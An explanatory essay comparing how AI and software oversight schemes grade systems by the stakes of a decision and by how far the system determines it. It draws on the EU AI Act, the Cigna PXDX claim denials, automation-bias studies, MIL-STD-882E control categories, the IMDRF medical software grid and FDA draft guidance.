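# Grading AI oversight by how much the system determines a decision, and not only by what is at stake

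## What is being graded: the stakes of a decision and the system's part in it

AI systems filter email, screen job applicants, suggest readings of medical scans and help prepare court rulings. Supervising them all equally closely would make little sense, so laws and technical standards sort them into risk tiers, with the same oversight duties for every system in a tier. A scheme can assign tiers based on how much harm a wrong decision would do, how far the system rather than a person determines the decision, or both.

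A spam filter alone decides where a message goes. Google says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, too many for people to check first. If the filter gets one wrong, somebody usually misses a newsletter. Another tool might give a judge one fact before sentencing, such as the number of hearings the defendant has missed. A wrong sentence can keep someone in prison for years. But the judge also has the witnesses, the police file and the lawyers' arguments, and might well have passed the same sentence without the tool.

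Severity, also called the stakes, is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Causal share is how far the system's output, rather than a person or other evidence, determines the outcome of a decision. A rough test for causal share is to change the output, hold everything else fixed, and see how often the outcome changes. Changing the spam filter's output nearly always changes the outcome, although severity is low. The court tool has high severity, but changing its output would probably seldom change the outcome.

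The EU AI Act broadly grades AI systems by how serious the stakes are. The European Commission lists spam filters as minimal risk and AI for preparing court rulings as high risk, though the Act has an exemption for systems that play a minor role, which a later section discusses.

Neither quantity is quite as simple as it looks in the example. A filter that blocks a job offer does real damage, so severity varies from message to message, and a scheme has to choose between grading a typical case and a bad one. Volume also matters, but severity and causal share both describe a single decision, so neither reflects it. If one in every 10,000 messages that Gmail blocks were legitimate, nearly 1,000 legitimate messages would be lost every minute.

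Why should causal share count at all, if severity already covers the harm? The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from a German regulator, gives the AI Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and causal share bears on the probability. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. If its output settles the matter, 5 people get a wrong decision. If a reviewer catches four of the five errors, one person does. That person is no better off than before, but there are fewer like them. (A reviewer can also add errors, by overruling the system when it was right.)

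### From supplying a fact to acting alone

An office that handles claims for a welfare benefit could give software any of five roles:

1. The system supplies information. It looks up the claimant's declared income and shows it to a caseworker.
2. It scores or ranks. It gives each claim a number, or moves the doubtful claims to the top of the pile.
3. It recommends. The caseworker sees "refuse" and has to accept or reject that.
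4. It acts unless a person objects. The refusal letter goes out after five days if no caseworker stops it.
5. It acts alone. The letter goes out, and the claimant's only recourse is an appeal.

This list gives a reasonable first guess at the system's causal share, but the guess can be badly wrong. A score may seem to play a modest part, but if the office refuses everyone who scores above 80, the score determines the decision and the caseworker only records it. In the fourth role, the system's share depends on whether the person can really object. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) how inadequately trained pilots hesitated or struggled to override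 it. Two fatal crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019.

Engineers had a scale for such roles long before any AI law existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and described ten levels ranging from human control to full automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

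Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman would grade the two separately and aim for high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the point and adds that designs can fail through too much automation and too little control, or the reverse. If this is right, the number of automated steps is a poor measure of causal share, because a heavily automated system may still let a person determine the outcome.

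### What a tier does, and what a wrong one costs

From 2 December 2027, makers of high-risk systems for the AI Act's sensitive uses will have to meet certain duties before they can sell these systems. The European Commission lists risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs, detailed documentation, clear information for the organisation that uses the system, human oversight, and robustness, security and accuracy. The Act introduces no rules for minimal-risk systems such as spam filters.

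Human oversight is the duty that most obviously takes up working hours. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for heavier oversight where the risk is high and allows lighter approaches where it is low. Some of its items illustrate the heavier kind. Two people review high-stakes decisions independently. Reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and do no other tasks while reviewing. The institution records every override, has outsiders audit the system and its operators, and regularly checks a sample of past decisions (for example, 10%). It also occasionally plants anomalies to keep reviewers attentive.

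A tier that is too high spends review time on decisions that did not need it. The delay can also cause harm. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) points to medical emergencies, where an extra layer of checking may hold up an urgent decision. A tier that is too low lets errors reach the people the decisions are about.

Both costs have dollar figures in the case of the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a Cigna system that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of approved tests and procedures and flags mismatches for denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests on the list typically cost about that much, so paying small claims had been cheaper than denying them. In 2014 Cigna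 considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. On those figures, a proper review of each denial would have cost more than the denial saved.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. He appealed and lost, then went to an outside reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found that it had been justified. Few patients go that far, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5% would appeal.

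### The declared role, the actual role, and blame

Doctors formally decided those claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and at Cigna a doctor did sign the denials. According to documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

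In nominal human review, a person has formal authority over the decision but in practice adopts the system's output. Data protection authorities have tried to distinguish this from real review. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), sets out an approach in which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's profile without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

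Users can therefore give a system a different role from the one its maker declared, even if the software doesn't change. This can happen with less hurried decisions too. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which classified people as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. It advises organisations to presume automation where operators rely heavily on recommendations, and to supervise the system as if it ran by itself.

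Reviewers can reasonably follow a system's recommendations often if the recommendations are good. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A reviewer can show this bias while working slowly and in good faith, so giving reviewers more time might fix nominal review without fixing the bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

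*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and may not carry over to a real clinic.

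Some evidence suggests smaller effects in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online participants tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. A randomised trial of a medical chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also suggests a smaller effect. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is decent evidence that the tool's causal share was small, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because an overall comparison of notes could easily miss a few cases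 in which doctors accepted bad advice.

People can also rely too little on an AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to switch to a wrong answer, but about as reluctant to accept correct advice. A low causal share is therefore not good in itself, because it may mean that people are ignoring a system that would have helped them.

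Blame after harm is a separate matter from both the declared role and the actual one. The Cigna doctor who signs a denial is formally responsible for it after giving it about a second of attention. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which the people near a system take the blame for failures that began inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices. Assigning blame means looking back at one event and at who owed what to whom, while setting a tier means judging thousands of decisions that nobody has made yet. Causal share matters to both but is not enough to decide either, and researchers have proposed several conflicting formal definitions of responsibility.

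Causal share is therefore awkward to regulate by. The declared role is easy to look up, but the maker writes the declaration and has a reason to write "advisory" if that word brings fewer duties. The actual role determines how many errors reach people, but it differs from office to office and may become visible only after release. The duties also change the causal share they are based on. Careful human review lowers a system's share, which is an argument for a lower tier, but a lower tier would permit less review, and the share would rise again. Severity has its own problems, but it does not change when someone hires more reviewers. The question for the cases that follow is whether anyone can define a system's part in a decision, measure it, and have it reported honestly once duties depend on it, all well enough to use it to set the tier.

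## Weapon-system software: the US military's control categories

Since at least 2012, the US military has graded the software in its weapons by severity and by something close to causal share. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, is a standard for finding and controlling hazards in military equipment, from design to disposal. The latest amendment, Change 1, appeared as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The definitions and matrix below come from the 2012 text.

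For hardware, MIL-STD-882E combines severity with probability. A manufacturer can estimate a valve's probability of failure by running a thousand valves until they fail. Software doesn't wear out, and because developers usually write it for one application, other programs' records are little help in estimating its chance of failing. Under an older rule in the US armed forces' joint handbook on software safety, engineers calculating the chance of an accident must set the probability of a software error to 1 unless they have analysis to justify a lower figure. The rule is quoted in a 2018 talk at a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association. For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

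### Four levels of severity, five of control

Severity describes the worst that a mishap could do. A mishap is an unintentional harm, so a missile that destroys its intended target has caused none, while one that hits a friendly aircraft has. Meeting any one criterion is enough to put a mishap in a level:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, significant environmental damage that is irreversible, or a loss of at least $10 million.
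- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that could put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: an injury or illness that costs no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000.

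The top level has no ceiling, so one death and a thousand deaths get the same grade.

Engineers also assign each software function that bears on safety to a control category, where a lower number means more control:

1. Autonomous. The software controls hardware that could cause a mishap, and there is no planned, safe way for a person or device to notice a fault and step in first.
2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. The category also covers a display that an operator must act on immediately, in a set way, to avoid a mishap.
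3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues a command that a person or another device has to complete, and independent backup safeguards cover each hazard. Software that supplies information for critical decisions belongs here too, if it has several such safeguards.
4. Influential. The software gives an operator information for a decision, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting.
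5. No safety impact. The software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls this use of control categories a unique feature of the standard. The categories track pass-through, the probability that an error by the system becomes an error in the final decision, more closely than they track causal share. Software that steers a missile on every flight determines nearly every outcome, but it could still be in category 2 if an independent device can stop a bad command.

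### The matrix and the work it requires

Severity and control together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

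The index sets the "level of rigor", meaning how much analysis and testing the software must go through.

| Index | Analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing |
| 4 | None required | Safety testing |
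| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the software has no bearing on safety | None |

The control category affects the index most when severity is high. Going from autonomous to influential moves the index from 1 to 3 in the catastrophic column and from 1 to 4 in the critical column. In the marginal column it moves only from 3 to 4, and in the negligible column it doesn't change.

An index of 1 means the software needs the most checking, but does not yet show whether it is dangerous. If a project leaves index 1 tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal risk assessment so that someone with the authority can accept a high risk.

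This arrangement avoids the circularity of requiring human review that itself lowers the system's causal share. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to analyse and test the software, which does not change its control category. Adding a safeguard can change the category, but a safeguard against a catastrophic or critical mishap is itself safety-critical, so engineers can't simply assume that it works.

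### One gun, three versions

Suppose software identifies targets for a gun that shoots down drones. It might mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone and kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic in every version.

In version (a), the software fires by itself and nothing can stop it in time, so it is category 1, with an index of 1. In version (b), the software announces a target and fires 20 seconds later unless an operator stops it. If the operator really can stop it, this is category 2, but the index is still 1. In version (c), the software only labels the aircraft on a screen, and the gun fires only if the operator decides to fire. This looks like category 4, with an index of 3. The developers must still analyse the requirements and architecture and test in depth, but they no longer have to analyse the detailed design or the code.

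So the operator's veto in version (b) saves the developers no work, though it would save some if the stakes were lower. If the weapon were a dazzling laser whose worst plausible accident was permanent partial loss of sight, severity would be rated critical and the three versions would get 1, 2 and 4.

American policy on autonomous weapons also groups the first two versions together. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) follows a 2023 directive in defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

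The grade for version (c) is open to argument. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and elsewhere the standard reserves that term for marginal and negligible mishaps. Information for critical decisions appears under category 3, provided there are several independent safeguards. A strict engineer might therefore put version (c) in category 3, which gives an index of 2 and brings back the design analysis. If the gun has no such safeguards, version (c) doesn't fit either definition well. The looser reading, which puts version (c) in category 4, also has some support, because the matrix has a cell for influential software with catastrophic severity, and that cell would have little use if the strict reading were right.

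### Why an operator is not enough

If the operator in version (b) has 20 seconds but needs 30 to check the helicopter's identity by radio, the veto is useless and version (b) is really version (a). The definitions therefore turn on whether there is time to step in. (The 2012 text makes a mess of this in one place. For urgent displays, it assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs, which is presumably the wrong way round.)

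For a similar reason, a check should be independent of the system's own identification of the target. If the operator's only evidence is the label on the screen, the operator will also mistake the helicopter for a drone. A useful check uses other evidence, such as a second sensor, or doesn't rely on identification at all, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the gun from pointing at friendly positions.

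An optional appendix to the standard gives example criteria for rating the risk from a software defect by how many barriers to a mishap remain. A barrier can be a human action or an interlock, which is a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds. If a defect leaves no independent interlock to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap, the risk is high. It is serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain. A person therefore counts the same as a device, and a lone operator still leaves a serious risk. Even this may overstate the protection an operator provides, because people often follow automated advice that is wrong.

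ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, rates a fault by its severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid the harm once the fault occurs. A fault is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could be expected to cope, and falls in the hardest class if fewer than 90% could. For a life-threatening fault in a very common driving situation, moving from the first of these classes to the second raises the required level of safety work from B to D, the highest. The military approach considers mainly what safeguards exist, rather than how many ordinary people would cope. Researchers can test how well people cope using real drivers, and I think it is a mistake to leave this kind of measure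 out of a weapons standard.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a 2025 paper on using the car standard in military projects, finds no direct alignment between the two standards' risk levels.

### Control can change after the design is finished

The scheme assumes that an engineer can determine the degree of control before anyone uses the weapon. That is reasonable for a mechanical stop but much less so for an operator. Suppose the software in version (c) labels 500 aircraft correctly in a row. The operator may start to fire as soon as a label appears, much as Cigna's doctors signed denials in about a second. The software's code and its "influential" classification would be unchanged, but little would prevent a wrong label from leading the operator to fire.

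The standard says engineers should reconsider the categories when they connect old software to a larger group of systems. It also requires the programme office to keep reviewing hazards after the weapon enters service, including when its users or missions change. But the mandatory sections don't require anyone to measure how often operators overrule the software, so a gradual change in operators' habits could easily go unrecorded.

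In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense treats human oversight as something to test. When a person monitors an AI system, testers need to measure whether information arrives in time, and the monitoring has to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. Some operators trust a system too much and others too little, so the department suggests training them or restricting who can do the job. It also expects forces to use a machine-learning system differently as developers revise the model. A control category therefore resembles a forecast of how people will behave, which testers can check but may have to recheck after an update.

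The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has started updating its rules, including the criteria for control authority. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the command's safety office, Mutuel (2024) judges that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which treats both people and automation as controllers. Analysts ask when a command would be unsafe because it is missing, given at all, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. The method covers training, doctrine and culture as well as faults, so it could identify an operator who has stopped checking labels.

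### Applying the scheme to machine learning

Machine learning also complicates the level of rigor. Index 1 requires engineers to analyse the code, but a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters. A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no straightforward meaning. Index 1 adds the analysis of design and code to what index 3 requires, but for a trained model that analysis may be the least informative part of the work.

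More testing can't fully make up for this. According to the guidebook, traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can cause a sudden, large change in the output. Aircraft designers know to expect trouble near the speed of sound, but usually no theory predicts where a model will have trouble. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also consider testing insufficient on its own. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness warns that ordinary software testing and analysis may not be enough for functions that can behave differently under the same conditions.

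One response is to build the independent safeguard into the machine. In runtime assurance, a monitor continuously assesses whether the model can be relied on, for example by checking whether the input resembles anything in the model's training data. If the model can't be relied on, the monitor switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative. This fits the logic of the control categories well, but testers then have to show that the monitor detects problems, that it switches in time, and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, attention and fatigue become concerns again.

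Official guidance so far keeps the 2012 scheme and adds to it. A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on machine learning. A 2024 status report, also for the NDIA, listed 62 gaps in the standard and set out a plan to revise it in stages, as 882F and then 882G. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe a Pentagon course that teaches Change 1 together with separate guidance on machine learning and level of rigor, including a criticality index for AI functions. The 2025 guidebook still refers readers to MIL-STD-882E for safety engineering and leaves a fuller discussion to later releases. An Air Force test-centre supplement was still using Change 1 in May 2026, with a modified matrix and control categories labelled A to E.

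Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, propose keeping the level of rigor but using it to set the depth of new analyses of the training data, the model, its place in the larger system and its operating conditions. They work for a safety contractor, so they have a commercial interest in extra analysis. Still, their warning that even a slight departure from the intended conditions can change a model's success rate significantly is plausible. A drone detector that passed every test in the desert might do badly over a forest, even though its index and completed paperwork would be the same.

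*Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (2024), by the Navy researchers Lange, Coronado and colleagues, would put part of this question to the commander. It describes the testing of machine learning as "not settled science". Before a mission, the commander would be asked whether the environment matches the training data, whether the developers applied enough rigor for this particular use, and whether extra monitoring could compensate for any shortfall.

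## Medical software and drug applications: two grids that combine influence with severity

Most medical software produces information, such as a probable diagnosis, and a clinician decides what to do with it. The military's control categories depend on whether anyone can step in before the software causes harm. They don't help much here, because on paper a clinician nearly always can. Medical regulators have tried two other ways to grade a system's part in a decision. An international grid from 2014 grades it by what the output is for, and American draft guidance from 2025, on AI in drug applications, grades it by how much other evidence there is. Both then combine this grade with something close to severity.

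### What the output is for

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, set out its grid in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually called N12. The grid covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a medical machine, such as a phone app for diagnosing patients from MRI images, but not the code that runs an infusion pump.

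The columns of the grid show how significant the software's information is to a healthcare decision:

- Treat or diagnose: someone will act on the output immediately or soon. The software provides treatment, for instance through a connected device, or it detects or diagnoses a condition.
- Drive clinical management: the output guides the next test or treatment. It helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or use a drug safely, sorts patients by urgency, or identifies early signs of disease.
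- Inform clinical management: the output won't trigger any action soon. It sets out options or gathers relevant information in one place.

The rows describe the patient's condition:

- Critical: accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.
- Serious: accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. The disease progresses moderately and is often curable.
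- Non-serious: accuracy is important but not critical. The disease progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Category IV | Category III | Category II |
| Serious | Category III | Category II | Category I |
| Non-serious | Category II | Category I | Category I |

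Category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest. The categories can be reproduced by scoring the columns 3, 2 and 1 from left to right and the rows 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, then adding each cell's two scores and subtracting 2. The only exception is the bottom right cell, where the result would be 0 but the category is I. A step down in the software's role therefore lowers the category as much as a step down in the severity of the patient's condition. The software's role also matters about as much in a mild case as in a grave one, whereas the military's control categories matter most when a mishap could kill.

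Two of the examples in N12 concern skin lesions. One program maps a lesion's growth patterns and identifies whether it is malignant. Skin cancer can kill, so this is diagnosis in a critical condition, which is category IV. Another program photographs a lesion and tracks its growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses to make the diagnosis. The condition is still critical, but the program only aids the diagnosis, so it is category III. A program that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later is category I.

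Other examples are harder to place. One program uses wearable sensors to monitor elderly patients with several chronic conditions, and alerts caregivers to a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection. The IMDRF puts it in category I, as software that "informs" in a serious condition. But the IMDRF's definitions list identifying early signs of disease under "drive", which would make it category II. A fragile group of patients is one sign of a critical condition, so a grader who also considered these patients fragile would arrive at category III. Reasonable graders could agree on what the program does and still put it in any of these three categories.

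The rows also don't quite measure severity, because they describe how dangerous and urgent the illness is, not how much harm a wrong decision would do. The two usually go together, but they differ in one of the IMDRF's examples, software that calculates how much insulin a diabetic patient should take with a meal. It is category II because the condition is not normally time-critical. Diabetes develops slowly, but a large overdose of insulin can become life-threatening within hours. The IMDRF partly addresses this in a note that software for lay people in a serious condition counts as critical if they have no support from specialists. That note would move the calculator to category III if patients use it on their own.

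The rows of the grid also reflect the chance of catching an error. According to the IMDRF, time pressure in a critical condition may affect the user's ability to reflect on the output. For the two milder rows, the IMDRF assumes that the slower pace or gentler treatment gives users a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. This is a point about pass-through, and it depends on users spending the extra time checking the output. Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, even though they were not dealing with emergencies.

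### Reliance matters for safety but not for the category

The IMDRF lists sixteen aspects of medical software and its surroundings that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including how far users rely on the output, whether they can detect an error in it, and how transparent the inputs and methods are. Anyone estimating causal share or pass-through would start with these. But the category depends only on the role of the information and the patient's condition, because a manufacturer can state both as part of the software's intended purpose. The IMDRF says the remaining aspects "do not influence the determination of the category".

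This choice is defensible because regulators want to grade a product before anyone has used it. The same program might also provide a second opinion in a teaching hospital and the only opinion in a rural clinic at night, and its manufacturer would find it awkward to have a different category for each customer.

The drawback is that the category stays the same when users' behaviour changes. The IMDRF warns that users may become used to software, rely on it too much and then fail to question inaccurate output. It also warns that software can change how a clinic works unexpectedly, and that users sometimes find workarounds that bypass safety features. It advises manufacturers to explain the software's limitations and involve users in the design. They should reconsider the category when a change to the software alters its stated purpose, but that purpose stays the same if a hospital ward gradually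 stops checking the output.

A safeguard elsewhere doesn't change the category either. Software keeps its own category when it is one module in a larger system, so the program that diagnoses skin cancer stays in category IV even if the clinic also sends every lesion to a pathologist. This is stricter than the military approach, in which an independent safeguard can move software to a less demanding control category. The advantage is that manufacturers can't lower a category by pointing to a check that their customers may never carry out.

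Manufacturers may be able to lower their software's category by changing the wording. Replacing "diagnose" with "aid in diagnosis" moves software for a critical condition from category IV to III, even if the code is identical. The definition of intended purpose offers some protection because it covers the specifications and instructions as well as the label. A manual that told doctors to treat on the result would contradict the milder wording. Under N12 alone, manufacturers also have little reason to cheat, since no duties follow from the category. The IMDRF describes the grid as a way to identify levels of impact, not as a regulatory classification.

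In January 2025 the IMDRF added *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, which leaves N12's nine cells unchanged. Some readers of the draft thought it would replace N12. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's trade association, asked for a sentence saying it wouldn't, and the final version includes one.

N81 covers more software, including the code inside machines such as infusion pumps, and recommends a much fuller description of it. Manufacturers should consider describing the intended users and setting, the inputs and outputs, how these fit into the clinical workflow, and how the software may change. The IMDRF now lists "varied degrees of autonomy" among the features that can make software risky. It also treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts,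 so a version for the rural clinic could have its own description.

This is an improvement, because a description of the workflow should at least show whether anyone is supposed to check the output. A regulator could later compare the description with what a hospital actually does. But the manufacturer still writes the description, and N81 gives no guidance on how to use it to assign a class.

### When the categories affect the law

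*SaMD classification*, a guide from Greenlight Guru, which sells software to device makers, describes the IMDRF categories as not widely used on their own. According to the guide, they are mainly useful in Europe, where the official guidance MDCG 2019-11 maps them to legal classes.

Those classes come from the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III, the strictest, if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A similar rule covers software that monitors the body, and all other medical software is class I. Rule 11 therefore grades software that informs decisions by the severity of the harm those decisions could cause, and does not distinguish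 between software that determines a decision and software that provides one of many facts considered.

The guidance comes from a group that represents the member states' authorities, and it brings the distinction back by placing the EU classes on the IMDRF grid:

| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
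| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells have the same class. Moving from "diagnose" to "inform" lowers the class by two steps for cancer software and by none for software for a minor complaint. Every class from IIa upwards requires an outside body to assess the manufacturer, so within this table a smaller role for the software can make the assessment lighter but can't remove the requirement.

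The top right cell seems to conflict with the regulation. If software merely informs a decision that could kill the patient, a literal reading of Rule 11 puts it in class III, but the table puts it in class IIa. Guidance can't override a regulation, so a manufacturer who relies on that cell is taking a legal risk. The authorities revised the guidance in June 2025, and that December the European Commission proposed broader reforms to device law that would rewrite Rule 11.

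US law uses something closer to causal share to decide whether software is a medical device. Since 2016, section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, no matter how well their output is explained. The maker must give professionals the opportunity to check a recommendation, but doesn't have to show that they use it. A program that recommends an antibiotic and displays the guideline and lab results behind its choice might qualify, even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading them. Even a clear explanation can be a poor basis for review, because the reasons displayed with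 a neural network's recommendation may not be what produced it.

### How much other evidence there is

The other grid, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has a narrower purpose. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs or to do office work such as drafting an application. The guidance draws on the FDA drug centre's experience with over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

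A company starts by stating the question the model will help answer. It then describes the model's "context of use", which covers what the model will do and whether other evidence will also be used to answer the question. Next it rates the model on two scales. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer could be. Model risk combines the two and rises with either. In the remaining four steps, the company plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and judges whether the model is good enough for this use.

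The FDA wants companies to rate the two scales separately. They should assess decision consequence "irrespective of how modeling is used" and consider both the probability and the severity of harm. This separates the scales more cleanly than the IMDRF grid does, because the IMDRF's definition of the patient's condition includes the user's chance of noticing an error. Neither scale has numerical thresholds, and the FDA expects the ratings to involve expert judgement and discussion between the company and FDA staff.

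The FDA works through two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, and the data showed that some people were at low risk. For a new trial, the company proposes using a model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values. People in the low-risk group would go home after the dose. Model influence is high because the model alone determines who is in that group. Decision consequence is also high because someone wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction where proper treatment isn't available, so the overall model risk is high.

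In the other example, a factory fills vials with an injectable drug, and an AI system checks the fill volume from images of every vial. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, for instance when a nurse can't draw a full dose and combines two vials, so decision consequence is high again. But the factory also measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch before releasing it, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

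The rating affects how much the company has to prove. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria for a high-risk model and may request full details of the model, its training data and its evaluation, while it may ask for very little for some low-risk models. As with the military's level of rigor, the extra work doesn't change how much influence the model has.

In the vial example, "low" influence seems right for deciding whether to release the batch, but much too low for deciding whether a particular vial contains a full dose. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials and the factory measures 50. If a faulty nozzle underfills 5% of the batch and the AI system misses all of those vials, the chance that at least one turns up in the sample is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the system misses a single underfilled vial, the chance is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The sample is therefore a good check on faults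 that run through a batch, but almost useless for catching an isolated bad vial.

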